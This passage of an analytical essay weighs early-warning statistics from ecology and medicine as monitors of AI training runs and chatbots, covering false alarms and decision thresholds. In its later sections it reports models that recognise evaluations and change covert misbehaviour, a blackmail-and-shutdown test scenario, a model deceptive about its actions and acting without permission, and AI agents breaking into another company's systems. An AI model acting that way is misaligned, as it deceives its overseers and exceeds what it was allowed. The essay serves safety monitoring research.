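Researchers usually can't measure *r*, but they can take regular readings of the system. A simple model of those readings is

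*x*(*t* + 1) = *φx*(*t*) + noise

where *x* is now the distance from the stable state and *φ* is the share of that distance still left at the next reading. As recovery slows, *φ* rises towards 1. Each reading then resembles the one before it more closely, and the correlation between successive readings (the autocorrelation) is equal to *φ*.

The readings also spread out more, because old disturbances are still fading when new ones arrive. If each new disturbance has variance *σ*², the variance *V* of the readings settles where *V* = *φ*²*V* + *σ*², which gives *V* = *σ*²/(1 − *φ*²).

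| *φ* (autocorrelation) | Share of a disturbance left after five readings | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33*σ*² |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96*σ*² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26*σ*² |

Most of the increase in *φ* comes late. If *φ* is 0.5 when *r* = 1, it rises to only 0.61 by the time *r* has fallen halfway to zero, and it doesn't reach 0.9 until *r* has fallen by about 98%. A system can therefore move much of the way to a tipping point while its readings look almost normal.

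In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues argued in *Nature* that rising variance and autocorrelation could warn of abrupt change in very different systems, including the brain before an epileptic seizure. This was attractive because researchers would need only a series of readings from a system, not a detailed model of it.

Experiments have since confirmed the effect in some cases. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes yeast that recovered more slowly as researchers reduced its density towards the point of collapse, and cyanobacteria that did the same as they approached a threshold set by light. In a larger experiment, the warning signs appeared when researchers added a predator to a lake to force a sudden change in its food web, using a neighbouring lake as a control. In all three cases the researchers had good reason to expect a tipping point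 and could compare the system with controls or replicates.

### Testing a rising trend

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have only one series of readings. They calculate the variance or autocorrelation in a window that slides along the series, then use Kendall's *τ* to measure how consistently that value rises. To find *τ*, they compare every pair of windows, subtract the number of pairs that show a fall from the number that show a rise, and divide by the total number of pairs. If four successive windows have variances of 1.2, 1.5, 1.4 and 2.0, five of the six pairs show a rise and one shows a fall, so *τ* = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The value of *τ* ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

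A high *τ* is weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings. With 40 readings and a window of 20, each window has 19 readings in common with the next, so a chance rise lasts for many windows. The usual significance test assumes that the values are independent, so it produces far too many false alarms. One stable system that Boettiger and Hastings simulated had a *τ* of 0.7 for autocorrelation.

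To address this, researchers estimate how often a stable system produces a trend that strong. They fit a model with constant *φ* to the data, simulate it hundreds of times, calculate *τ* for each simulation, and compare the real *τ* with the simulated values. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a second model, in which the system was approaching a tipping point. They simulated each model 500 times to estimate both the false positive rate and the share of approaching collapses that an alarm would detect.

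They did this for three series. The first was a simulated population in a worsening environment. The second came from one tank in an experiment in which researchers drove water fleas towards a population crash. Boettiger and Hastings chose that tank because its variance had risen. The third was an Antarctic ice-core record of the approach to an ice age. The table gives the results for rising variance.

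| Series | Readings | False positive rate when 90% of collapses are detected | Collapses detected when the false positive rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 25% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 5.0% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 5.4% |

An alarm that went off at random in 5% of cases would detect 5% of collapses, so for the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance was about as good as guessing. The conditions were also favourable, because the simulated systems behaved as the theory assumes, and a real system might not.

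Boettiger and Hastings got better results by directly comparing how well the two models fitted each series. At a false positive rate of 5%, this detected 61% of collapses for the simulated population, 34% for the water fleas and 100% for the ice core. So the longer series contained enough information to tell the two models apart, but the trend in variance did not capture it. The comparison works only if one of the two models is roughly right, though, and nobody has an equally well-established pair of equations for AI training.

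### Collapses without slowing, and slowing without collapse

Critical slowing down occurs when a system is in a stable state and an outside condition slowly weakens that state. The disturbances to the system also have to be small, and someone has to measure the right quantity often enough to see the system recover from them.

Some abrupt changes don't meet these conditions. A sudden increase in fishing can push a fish population below the level from which it can recover. The stable state doesn't weaken beforehand, so there is no slowing to detect. A chance run of bad years can have the same effect on a population that nobody is disturbing. The environment can also worsen so fast that the system passes its tipping point before a trend has time to appear.

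Other systems do have a tipping point but may not show the usual warning signs before it. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a prey population with chaotic swings, in which the variance falls as predation rises towards the level that wipes out the prey, so anyone watching for rising variance would be reassured. In another model, with young animals, adults and predators, the warning signs appeared only when the disturbances affected the young, and then only in the counts of young animals.

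Slowing can also occur when no collapse is coming. In one grazing model that Boettiger and colleagues discuss, the average prey population changes smoothly as grazing increases, with no tipping point. Variance and autocorrelation still rise for a time before falling. During the rise, these signals may not distinguish this gradual change from the approach to a crash.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

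Real collapses are rare, so researchers have often tested warning signals on historical ones. They take a lake or climate record with a known abrupt change and look for warning signs in the data just before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this method can make a useless signal look good.

The name comes from a mistake in criminal trials. In a case that reached the California Supreme Court in 1968, an expert witness calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The lower court convicted a defendant who matched. But even if an innocent person is very unlikely to match, a person who matches may still be innocent. Among millions of people, several might match, and the police had gone looking for one who did. The Supreme Court reversed the decision.

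Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a threshold. They kept every condition constant, so the population never approached a tipping point. Even so, 266 of the simulated populations eventually died out through an unlucky run of deaths (the paper gives the total number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another). For each collapse, the researchers calculated *τ* for variance and autocorrelation, using only readings from before the population fell below the threshold.

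Many of the populations that collapsed had much higher values of *τ* than populations in general. This is because a population can reach the threshold by chance only through a string of losses in quick succession. During that string, each reading is close to the one before and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. By selecting populations that had collapsed, the researchers also selected for this pattern.

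At the time of the alarm, a population in that position was still more likely to recover than to die out, so the later collapses don't make these successful warnings. The signal looked reliable only because the sample excluded populations that drifted away and came back.

The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots. Suppose a company collects 100 conversations that ended in harmful advice and finds that the model's activations drifted beforehand in 80 of them. It can't conclude that drifting conversations usually end badly, because it hasn't counted the conversations that drifted and then returned to normal. It needs a sample chosen without regard to how the conversations ended.

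Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments, in which researchers follow every copy of a system, not just those that collapse. Such experiments are difficult with lakes and impossible with ice ages, but AI developers can repeat a training run with a different random seed. Nghiem and colleagues avoided the mistake of studying only the bad outcomes by testing their trait-space monitor on harmless runs as well as harmful ones.

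### Epileptic seizures

Researchers can test the theory on many abrupt changes in the same system by studying epileptic seizures. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, used 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients whom doctors were assessing for surgery. The recordings covered 1,647 sites and 105 seizures.

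The researchers calculated variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds. They then compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, excluding the hour after a seizure began. As a control, they shuffled the intervals between each patient's seizures to create 19 sets of false seizure times. A place in the brain counted only if its readings distinguished the periods before real seizures from the rest of the recording better than they did for any of the 19 false sets.

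Autocorrelation passed this test at 235 places in the patients' brains, and variance passed at 190. About 82 would be expected to pass by chance. But at most of the places that passed, the readings changed in the wrong direction, towards what Wilkat and colleagues call "critical speeding up". After further checks, only two or three patients showed signs of slowing, at 1% to 2% of the places measured.

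Both indicators also rose and fell strongly every 24 hours, probably in part because of sleep. In a single recording, a rise over the four hours before a seizure could easily be part of this daily cycle, and similar rises occurred at times far from any seizure. Scheduled changes in AI training could cause a similar problem. For example, many developers reduce the size of the updates towards the end of a run, which would make the weights fluctuate less whether or not the model was becoming harmful.

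The result counts against the idea that two general-purpose statistics will warn of abrupt change in any system. It doesn't mean that seizures are unpredictable, as Wilkat and colleagues note that decades of research have identified other predictors.

### Honey bee colonies

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the system could show critical slowing down at all, whether anyone could detect it in the available data, and whether detecting it would help predict which bee colonies will collapse.

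For the first question, the researchers analysed three mathematical models of a colony. In all three, a rising death rate among foraging bees slowly weakens the colony until its only stable size is zero, and theory predicts slowing as the colony approaches that point. For the second, they simulated one of the models with random disturbances. With a year of data, neither variance nor autocorrelation showed a lasting significant trend, however often they sampled. In a much longer simulation, a significant trend emerged only after about 1,600 days, more than four years, whereas the mites that cause most colony losses can destroy a colony in one or two years.

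For the third question, they used temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten Italian hives in 2018. Five hives were heavily infested with mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two groups by the trend in each indicator, where 0.5 is chance.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
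| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives, so the rise did not help predict which colonies would collapse. A study of only the infested hives could have reported that the warning signals worked.

Proverbio and colleagues point out that a fall in average temperature did slightly better than the indicators from the theory. With only five hives in each group, though, an indicator unrelated to collapse would score between 0.32 and 0.68 about 69% of the time, and every value in the table lies in that range. The hive data therefore can't show whether temperature or variance is useful. The simulations are a stronger reason for pessimism, because they show that the data would be too short even if the theory were right.

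### Does a training run or a conversation qualify?

The first of these three questions raises a problem for AI models. In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer switches the model to new data at the first step and keeps training on it. This is more like a single large shock than a slow worsening of conditions. The model starts moving towards a new state immediately, and there is no stable state left to weaken. In the trait-space study, when training changed all the weights, the activations had moved their full distance within ten steps.

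Some kinds of training come closer. A developer could add bad data very gradually, or a model could go through a long plateau, as networks do before grokking. Even then, there would be too few readings. The trait-space study had 13 checkpoints per run, fewer than the 16 readings of the water fleas. Saving a checkpoint at every step would help, but only if the run lasts much longer than the model takes to recover from a disturbance.

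A conversation fits the theory even less well. The model's weights don't change, so only the text so far develops, and one message from the user can change it drastically. For example, a jailbreak prompt that asks the model to play a villain is a shock, and the exchanges before it contain no information about whether it is coming. Most conversations are also too short for a sliding window. A user who leads a model astray over several hundred messages would be closer to the slow change in the theory.

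AI developers have a large advantage over ecologists because they can disturb a system and watch it recover. Wilkat and colleagues note that this is the ideal way to look for slowing, and that researchers use natural fluctuations because they usually can't do it. A developer can copy a model at every checkpoint, fine-tune the copy for a few steps on insecure code, resume training it on the original data, and count the steps until its answers are normal again. If that number rose before harm appeared in the main run, and did not rise in a matched benign control, the increase would be direct evidence of critical slowing down. The test would also show whether the theory is worth pursuing for AI models before anyone builds a monitor based on it.

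### A formula for chatbots

Johnson and Huo (2026), two physicists at George Washington University, propose a different kind of tipping point, which occurs within a model's answers. Their paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, gives a formula for how many acceptable words a chatbot will write before it switches to undesirable ones. It appeared as a preprint in February and in the journal *Patterns* in October. The formula doesn't involve slow recovery, so the poor record of variance and autocorrelation isn't evidence against it.

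The formula compares activations. For each topic, Johnson and Huo choose six phrases that express a good answer, such as that the Earth is round, and six that express a bad one. They record the model's activations for these phrases in the second-to-last layer and average each group, which gives one list of numbers for good (*B*) and one for bad (*D*). They do the same for each part of the conversation so far (*P*). They measure how well two lists match by their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The number of good tokens before the switch is then

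*n*\* = Σ (*P*·*B* − *P*·*D*) exp(*P*·*B*/*T*) / [(*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) exp(*B*·*B*/*T*)]

rounded up to a whole number. The top line measures how strongly the conversation so far favours a good answer. The bottom line measures how strongly each new good word then favours a bad one. The exponentials reflect how much attention the model pays to each item, and *T* is a constant set by the model's design.

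In the paper's two-dimensional example, the prompt is (0.4, −0.3), good is (0.8, 0) and bad is (0.9, 0.5). The prompt matches good better than bad, by 0.32 to 0.21, so the model begins by producing good words. But good matches bad (0.72) better than it matches itself (0.64), so each good word makes a bad one more likely. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the formula, describes the model's attention as spreading more thinly over the growing number of good words until it snaps towards the bad.

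Earlier messages can bring the switch forward or delay it. Suppose the conversation consists of the prompt, two other remarks and the prompt again. If each remark is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards bad, the formula predicts a switch after one good token. If each is (−0.2, −0.2), and *T* is 1, it predicts a switch after four good tokens. When the numerator is negative, the model should give a bad answer at once. When the numerator is positive and the denominator is negative, good answers can continue indefinitely.

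This early-warning claim is unusually specific about the signal, the method and the period, and a test could easily show it to be wrong. The geometry has a weakness, however. Good can match bad better than it matches itself only if *D* is a longer arrow than *B*, and the length of *D* might depend on the wording of the researchers' phrases as well as their meaning. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases, the range of estimates for many combinations of model and prompt included zero, so they couldn't tell from the phrases alone which way the model leaned. They put more weight on the agreement among all six models, which leaned the same way on the prompts about a flat Earth and about vaccines.

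### How well the formula has done

The preprint tests the formula on six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model continued the same few prompts for 300 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Anthropic's Claude classified every sentence as acceptable or undesirable, and its labels agreed with human labels. There were 18 combinations of model and prompt, not counting the control prompt.

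In 16 of the 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable sentences would appear. Both failures involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the words resemble the bad answer although the sentence is true. But the models usually went wrong straight away, so a rule that always predicted an immediate switch would have been right in 13 cases, three fewer than the formula.

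Johnson and Huo report a p-value of 0.0007 for getting 16 of 18 cases right, but this compares the formula with tossing a coin. A method that was right 72% of the time, as the simple rule was, would get at least 16 right about 9% of the time. Both calculations assume that the 18 cases are independent, but they came from giving the same few prompts to closely related models.

They also report that the formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, leaving out two that were too close to call. This is weaker evidence than it seems. They dated the switch by comparing the model's activations with the same *B* and *D* that appear in the formula, so the outcome was not independent of the signal. The prediction also uses the first token the model generates, so when the switch is immediate, it is concurrent detection and not a forecast.

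The "undesirable" category is also too broad, because it included sentences that were merely off-topic or garbled as well as ones that were false or harmful. Small models that always choose the most probable token often go off topic or repeat themselves, so a correct prediction of "undesirable" output may have little to do with danger.

The published version covers seven models. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports 19 correct out of 21, while the announcement in Homeland Security News Wire, *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*, reports 18 out of 19. The second figure probably leaves out two close cases, as the preprint did. According to Nautilus, the formula works best when one good and one bad answer dominate, and less well when several answers compete.

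The most detailed published criticism comes from Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield. In the Live Science article *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, he said that reducing a huge system to one tiny component was "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He objected that the simplified model can't represent safety training, that the tests used old, basic models instead of the assistants people use, and that the results weren't significant. Johnson replied that the models have the same mechanical blueprint as the most advanced systems, and that some have billions of parameters.

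Johnson is right about size, at least for the published version. iXBT Live's *Физики нашли способ предсказать, когда ИИ начнёт давать опасные советы* puts the largest of the seven models at 12 billion parameters. But testing a larger model without safety training doesn't address Xing's main objection. In the preprint, Johnson and Huo argue that safety training can be represented after all, as a change in the positions of *B* and *D*, and that it could move them so far apart that the switch never happens for a given topic. They may be right, but they didn't test this on any model that had been through safety training.

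Johnson and Huo's evidence about commercial chatbots is indirect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had sent 60 risky prompts to ChatGPT 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful. Johnson and Huo found patterns in these results that fit their formula. For example, the rate of harmful answers varied by topic, and answers got worse once a conversation had turned bad. Many other explanations would fit those patterns too, and nobody could calculate *n*\* and check it without access to ChatGPT's activations.

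A follow-up paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026), describes the switch as the moment when a model's internal state first crosses the boundary between a good region and a bad one. This version is more realistic because it accounts for many words interacting across the model's layers, but it still needs to be tested on conversations where the switch comes late. Researchers could run that test on open chatbots that have had safety training, with the phrases fixed in advance and an ordinary text classifier for comparison.

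## How often would an alarm be false, and when is it worth acting on?

When harm is rare, most alarms will be false, even if the monitor is seldom wrong. It can still make sense to act on one. Abandoning a training run should require stronger evidence than running extra tests, because a false alarm could waste millions of dollars in the first case but only a few days in the second.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

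The trait-space monitor of Nghiem and colleagues raised an alarm at 98.2% of dangerous checkpoints (its sensitivity) and at 2.0% of safe ones. Of its 218 alarms, 213 (about 98%) were correct. But 46% of the checkpoints in that test were dangerous, because the researchers had picked most of the data to cause harm. A developer's ordinary fine-tuning runs should be harmful much less often.

Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 runs, taking one reading in each, and 100 of the runs are harmful. With the same error rates, the monitor raises an alarm in 98 of the harmful runs and in 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So 98 of its 2,096 alarms, or about 5%, are correct.

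Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate. It states that

P(harm | alarm) = P(alarm | harm) × P(harm) / P(alarm)

where the vertical line means "given". The left side is the positive predictive value. An alarm can come from a harmful case or a harmless one, so P(alarm) is the sum of the two. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

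| Base rate | Correct alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 45,172 | 1,080 | 98% |
| 1% | 982 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |

A sensitivity of 98% means that the alarm goes off in 98% of harmful cases, not that 98% of alarms are right. Confusing the two is much like the prosecutor's fallacy.

An alarm that is right 5% of the time is still informative because it multiplies the odds of harm by *s*/*f*, about 49 here. The odds are 1 to 999 before the alarm and about 1 to 20 after it.

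The positive predictive value is very sensitive to the false positive rate, which is hard to measure. Nghiem and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 2.0%, with a range of 0.4% to 4.4% when they resampled whole runs. At a base rate of 1%, that range alone means the positive predictive value could be anywhere from 71% down to 18%. For half of all alarms to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would also have to be about 0.1%. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 3,000 independent harmless runs without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low, and the main test of the trait-space monitor had 12.

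The base rate is also uncertain and varies by type of training run. An alarm while a company fine-tunes a model on unchecked internet text is more likely to be correct than the same alarm during training on school maths. A developer can roughly estimate the rate for each type from its own records by counting how many past runs went wrong, including those whose harm was discovered only after release.

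### Checking again and again

Most monitors take many readings in each run. If each check of a harmless model has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 13 checks is

1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23%

The readings aren't independent, because neighbouring checkpoints are so alike. If all 13 readings in a run always gave the same result, the chance of a false alarm during the run would be 2%, the same as for a single reading.

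False alarms clustered in the trait-space study, where all five came from runs that later turned harmful. If false alarms had occurred independently at a rate of 2%, there would have been only a 4% chance of seeing none at the 156 checkpoints of the 12 harmless runs. The overall rate of 2.0% is therefore an average of 0% in the harmless runs and 5.3% at the safe checkpoints of the runs that turned harmful.

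Large developers may check far more often than every ten steps. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's activations at every token it generates. Even a classifier that raised a false alarm on only one token in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms per billion tokens.

One remedy is to wait for two alarms in a row, which delays the warning by one checkpoint. If errors were independent, this would cut the chance of a false alarm in 13 checks from 23% to about 0.5%. It helps much less if the monitor consistently reads too high for a particular model or dataset, because the next reading will also be too high.

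A different kind of test is more useful, such as having investigators read a sample of the model's answers after each alarm. Suppose they confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms. If their mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, then at a base rate of 0.1% the share of correct alarms rises from 5% to about 82%. The two stages together catch 88% of harmful cases, compared with 98% for the monitor alone.

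### When nothing bad follows

If the investigators find nothing, the alarm may be false, or it may have come before the harm. The model may also already be harmful in a way that the behavioural evaluation missed.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test, so the third possibility can't be dismissed as an excuse for a bad monitor. Some of the best evidence that models often recognise a test without mentioning it comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

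They used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 while it took 16 standard evaluations. In one, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and in the example they give, its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

In ten of the 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the rates: 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on the popular coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in conversations with real users.

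These figures also involve repeated checks, because a transcript counted as aware if the description of any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. If the automatic grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 39% of transcripts. The low rate for real users is good evidence that the grader's error rate is well below 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also set an approximate noise floor of 4%, based on two flagged transcripts out of 50 from their own company's coding sessions. But a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, so a rate of 6% or 7% on an evaluation isn't clearly above the noise floor.

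The descriptions can also be wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that their general themes were accurate about 64% of the time, but specific quotes or numbers only 24%. Nobody can directly check what the model represents, so the researchers tested the measure indirectly. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them. They also steered the model towards and away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure moved as expected. These results make the measure a reasonable way to compare evaluations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability, and in the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test.

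A model that recognises a coding benchmark may still solve the problem exactly as it would for a customer, so a model that recognises tests does not necessarily misbehave outside them. But awareness did affect behaviour in a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, which The Decoder also describes. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such signs.

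Evaluations can also miss harm because nobody thought to test for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that, during limited use by staff, a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

A developer can separate the three explanations with two experiments, one on the model as it is now and one on what it becomes.

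| Explanation | Test the same checkpoint harder | Continue training a copy in a sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is false | No harm | No more harm than in a matched benign control |
| The alarm is early | No harm | Harm appears within the stated period |
| The evaluation missed the harm | Harm appears | Harm probably persists, which adds little |

Testing harder means sampling more answers, asking about other kinds of harm, and making the prompts more realistic. A developer can also steer the model away from test awareness and see whether harmful answers become more common. Steering in any direction can make a model behave oddly, so the developer should also steer it by the same amount in random directions and compare the results.

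Researchers should fix the period and the list of further tests before the first alarm. Otherwise, anyone defending a signal can always say the tests were too weak. If the period ends and the tests find nothing, the alarm counts as false.

Until then, Bayes' rule shows how much each clean result should reassure them. Suppose an alarm has a 33% chance of being right, and the harder tests would find the harm 80% of the time if it were there. After a clean result, the chance of harm falls to

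0.33 × 0.2 / (0.33 × 0.2 + 0.67) ≈ 9%

This is much lower, but still nine times the base rate of 1%. The calculation covers only harm that is already present. If the alarm might have come before the harm, a clean result today is less reassuring.

### Earlier detection and better outcomes

Even a correct early alarm may be of no use. Doctors learned this from screening babies for neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue that releases chemicals into the urine. Japan began screening six-month-olds nationwide in the 1980s. The test found tumours in many children, nearly all of whom survived.

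In 2002 Freimut Schilling and colleagues reported a controlled trial in Germany. Nearly 1.5 million children had the urine test at about one year of age, and 2.1 million children in other German states served as the comparison group. Screening found neuroblastoma in 149 children, only three of whom had died by the time of the report. But the death rate from neuroblastoma was no lower in the screened group, at 1.3 per 100,000 children against 1.2 in the comparison group. Cancers that had spread widely were about equally common in both groups. William Woods and colleagues also found no fall in deaths in Quebec, and Japan ended its programme in 2004. A Japanese study in 2008 did find fewer deaths after screening began, but it compared children born in different periods.

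Survival looked so good because many neuroblastomas in infants disappear without treatment. Schilling and colleagues estimated that screening had found about seven tumours per 100,000 children that would never have caused illness, or roughly 100 of the 149. Finding a real abnormality that would never have done harm is called overdiagnosis. It differs from a false alarm because the tumour exists, but some of these children still had surgery or chemotherapy they didn't need.

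Lead-time bias can make screening look good even without overdiagnosis. Suppose a man will die of a cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If they find it at 67 because of his symptoms, he survives three years after diagnosis. If screening finds it at 62, he survives eight. Screening patients like him raises the share who are alive five years after diagnosis without lengthening anyone's life.

AI developers could make both mistakes. The GPT-4o model trained on 5% bad data had a raised toxic persona latent but never misbehaved on the evaluation used. A developer who discarded that model might think they had prevented harm, when it could equally be a case of overdiagnosis. Developers would fall for lead-time bias if they judged a monitor by how many steps of warning it gives. If they can repair a model as easily at step 60 as at step 30, an alarm at step 30 saves them only some computing time. Emergent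 misalignment may well be as easy to repair late as early, since a little good data can reverse it.

Acting on alarms also hides how many were unnecessary. If a developer stops every run that raises one, no harm follows any alarm, and the monitor appears to have prevented harm every time. The German doctors would have been similarly misled if they had looked only at the 149 children.

Medical researchers solved this problem by comparing deaths in whole populations with and without screening. A developer can do the same with far less effort by copying the model at each alarm, intervening on one copy, and letting the other continue training in a sealed environment. The number of copies left alone that turn harmful shows how many alarms were right. Comparing how much harm remains in each copy at the end of training shows how much the intervention helped. The developer would also need a third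 group of runs that relied only on behavioural tests, to learn whether the internal monitor is worth having.

### The cost of acting

If a developer acts on an alarm, it pays a cost *C* whether or not harm was coming. If it does nothing, it risks a loss *L* that acting would have averted. When the probability of harm is *p*, the expected loss from doing nothing is *pL*. Acting is therefore worthwhile when *pL* > *C*, or

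*p* > *C*/*L*

For example, suppose a harmful model would cost a company $20 million if it reached customers, and abandoning the run would cost $5 million. The company should then abandon the run only if the probability of harm is above 5/20, or 25%. An alarm that is right 5% of the time would not be enough to justify abandoning it.

The company could instead spend $100,000 on further tests that detect the harm 80% of the time when it is present and never give a false positive. If the tests detect harm, the company abandons the run, which costs $5 million but saves $20 million. When harm is coming, the tests therefore save an average of 0.8 × $15 million, or $12 million, so they are worth paying for if the probability of harm is above 0.1/12, or about 0.8%. At a probability of 5%, their expected benefit is $600,000, six times their cost. If they find nothing, the probability falls to about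 1%, and the company should continue the run.

When an alarm is right 33% of the time, abandoning the run at once would leave the company $1.6 million better off on average than doing nothing. Testing first is the better choice, because it would leave the company $3.9 million better off on average than doing nothing.

The conclusion changes if the possible loss is much larger. If harm would cost $1 billion, the threshold for abandoning the run drops to 0.5%. An alarm that is right 5% of the time far exceeds that threshold, and abandoning the run is better than testing first because the tests miss a fifth of harmful models. Someone who expects harm to be catastrophic can therefore reasonably abandon a run over an alarm that is usually false. Better monitors won't settle the argument, because it is then mostly about the size of *L*.

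*L* must also include only the loss that acting now would avert. If a later behavioural test would catch the problem, acting on the internal alarm averts only the extra loss from waiting for that test. Pauses, like tests, have a low threshold because they cause little disruption and the developer can reverse them.

### How much proof should researchers require?

A developer can use the decision rule to decide when to act. Some philosophers argue that the same reasoning applies to researchers deciding when the evidence is good enough to say that a signal predicts harm.

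Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that accepting hypotheses, which is part of a scientist's work, requires value judgments. No evidence proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. According to Rudner, how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

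The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will use it. He pointed out that the same hypothesis can serve many purposes. How sure we need to be that a vaccine contains no live virus depends on whether we will give it to children or to animals, and the scientist may not know which. Similarly, one company might use a misalignment monitor on a recipe assistant, while another uses the same monitor on an agent with access to bank accounts.

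Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 90% must accept the claim that 90% is the right figure, so the same problem returns. In 2000 Heather Douglas added a more practical argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science". She discussed experiments in which rats received dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists then disagreed about which slides of the rats' livers showed tumours. Before anyone calculates a probability, pathologists have to decide whether to count borderline slides as tumours. Counting them risks making dioxin seem too dangerous, and leaving them out risks making it seem too safe.

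For AI monitors, Jeffrey is right about the alarm threshold. Researchers can publish the false positive and false negative rates at many thresholds, and each developer can combine them with its own base rate and the consequences of each kind of error. But Douglas's point applies to the data behind those rates. Someone decided that an answer graded below 30 out of 100 was misaligned, that a rate of such answers above 6% was dangerous, and that refusals and incoherent answers didn't count.

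Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices. Nghiem and colleagues had a second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, regrade the answers, and all 36 runs kept the same label, so the choice of grader hardly mattered. When a choice does change the result, researchers should publish both results. They can't test every choice, so some value judgments will remain, but far fewer than Rudner's argument implies.

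The more serious difficulty is that the developer pays for a pause, while the public may bear much of the harm from a bad model. A developer that counts only its own losses uses too small an *L*, and so requires too high a probability before it acts. This is a reason for someone outside the training team to set the threshold.

### What developers did in 2026

In 2026, developers used internal signals mostly as a reason to investigate or pause, and cited behaviour when they explained some of their largest decisions. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems gave two reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Testers can observe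 both failures in a model's behaviour.

OpenAI's clearest use of activations is in monitoring. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. It also expanded the activation classifiers mentioned above. When a classifier flags a possible problem, automated investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

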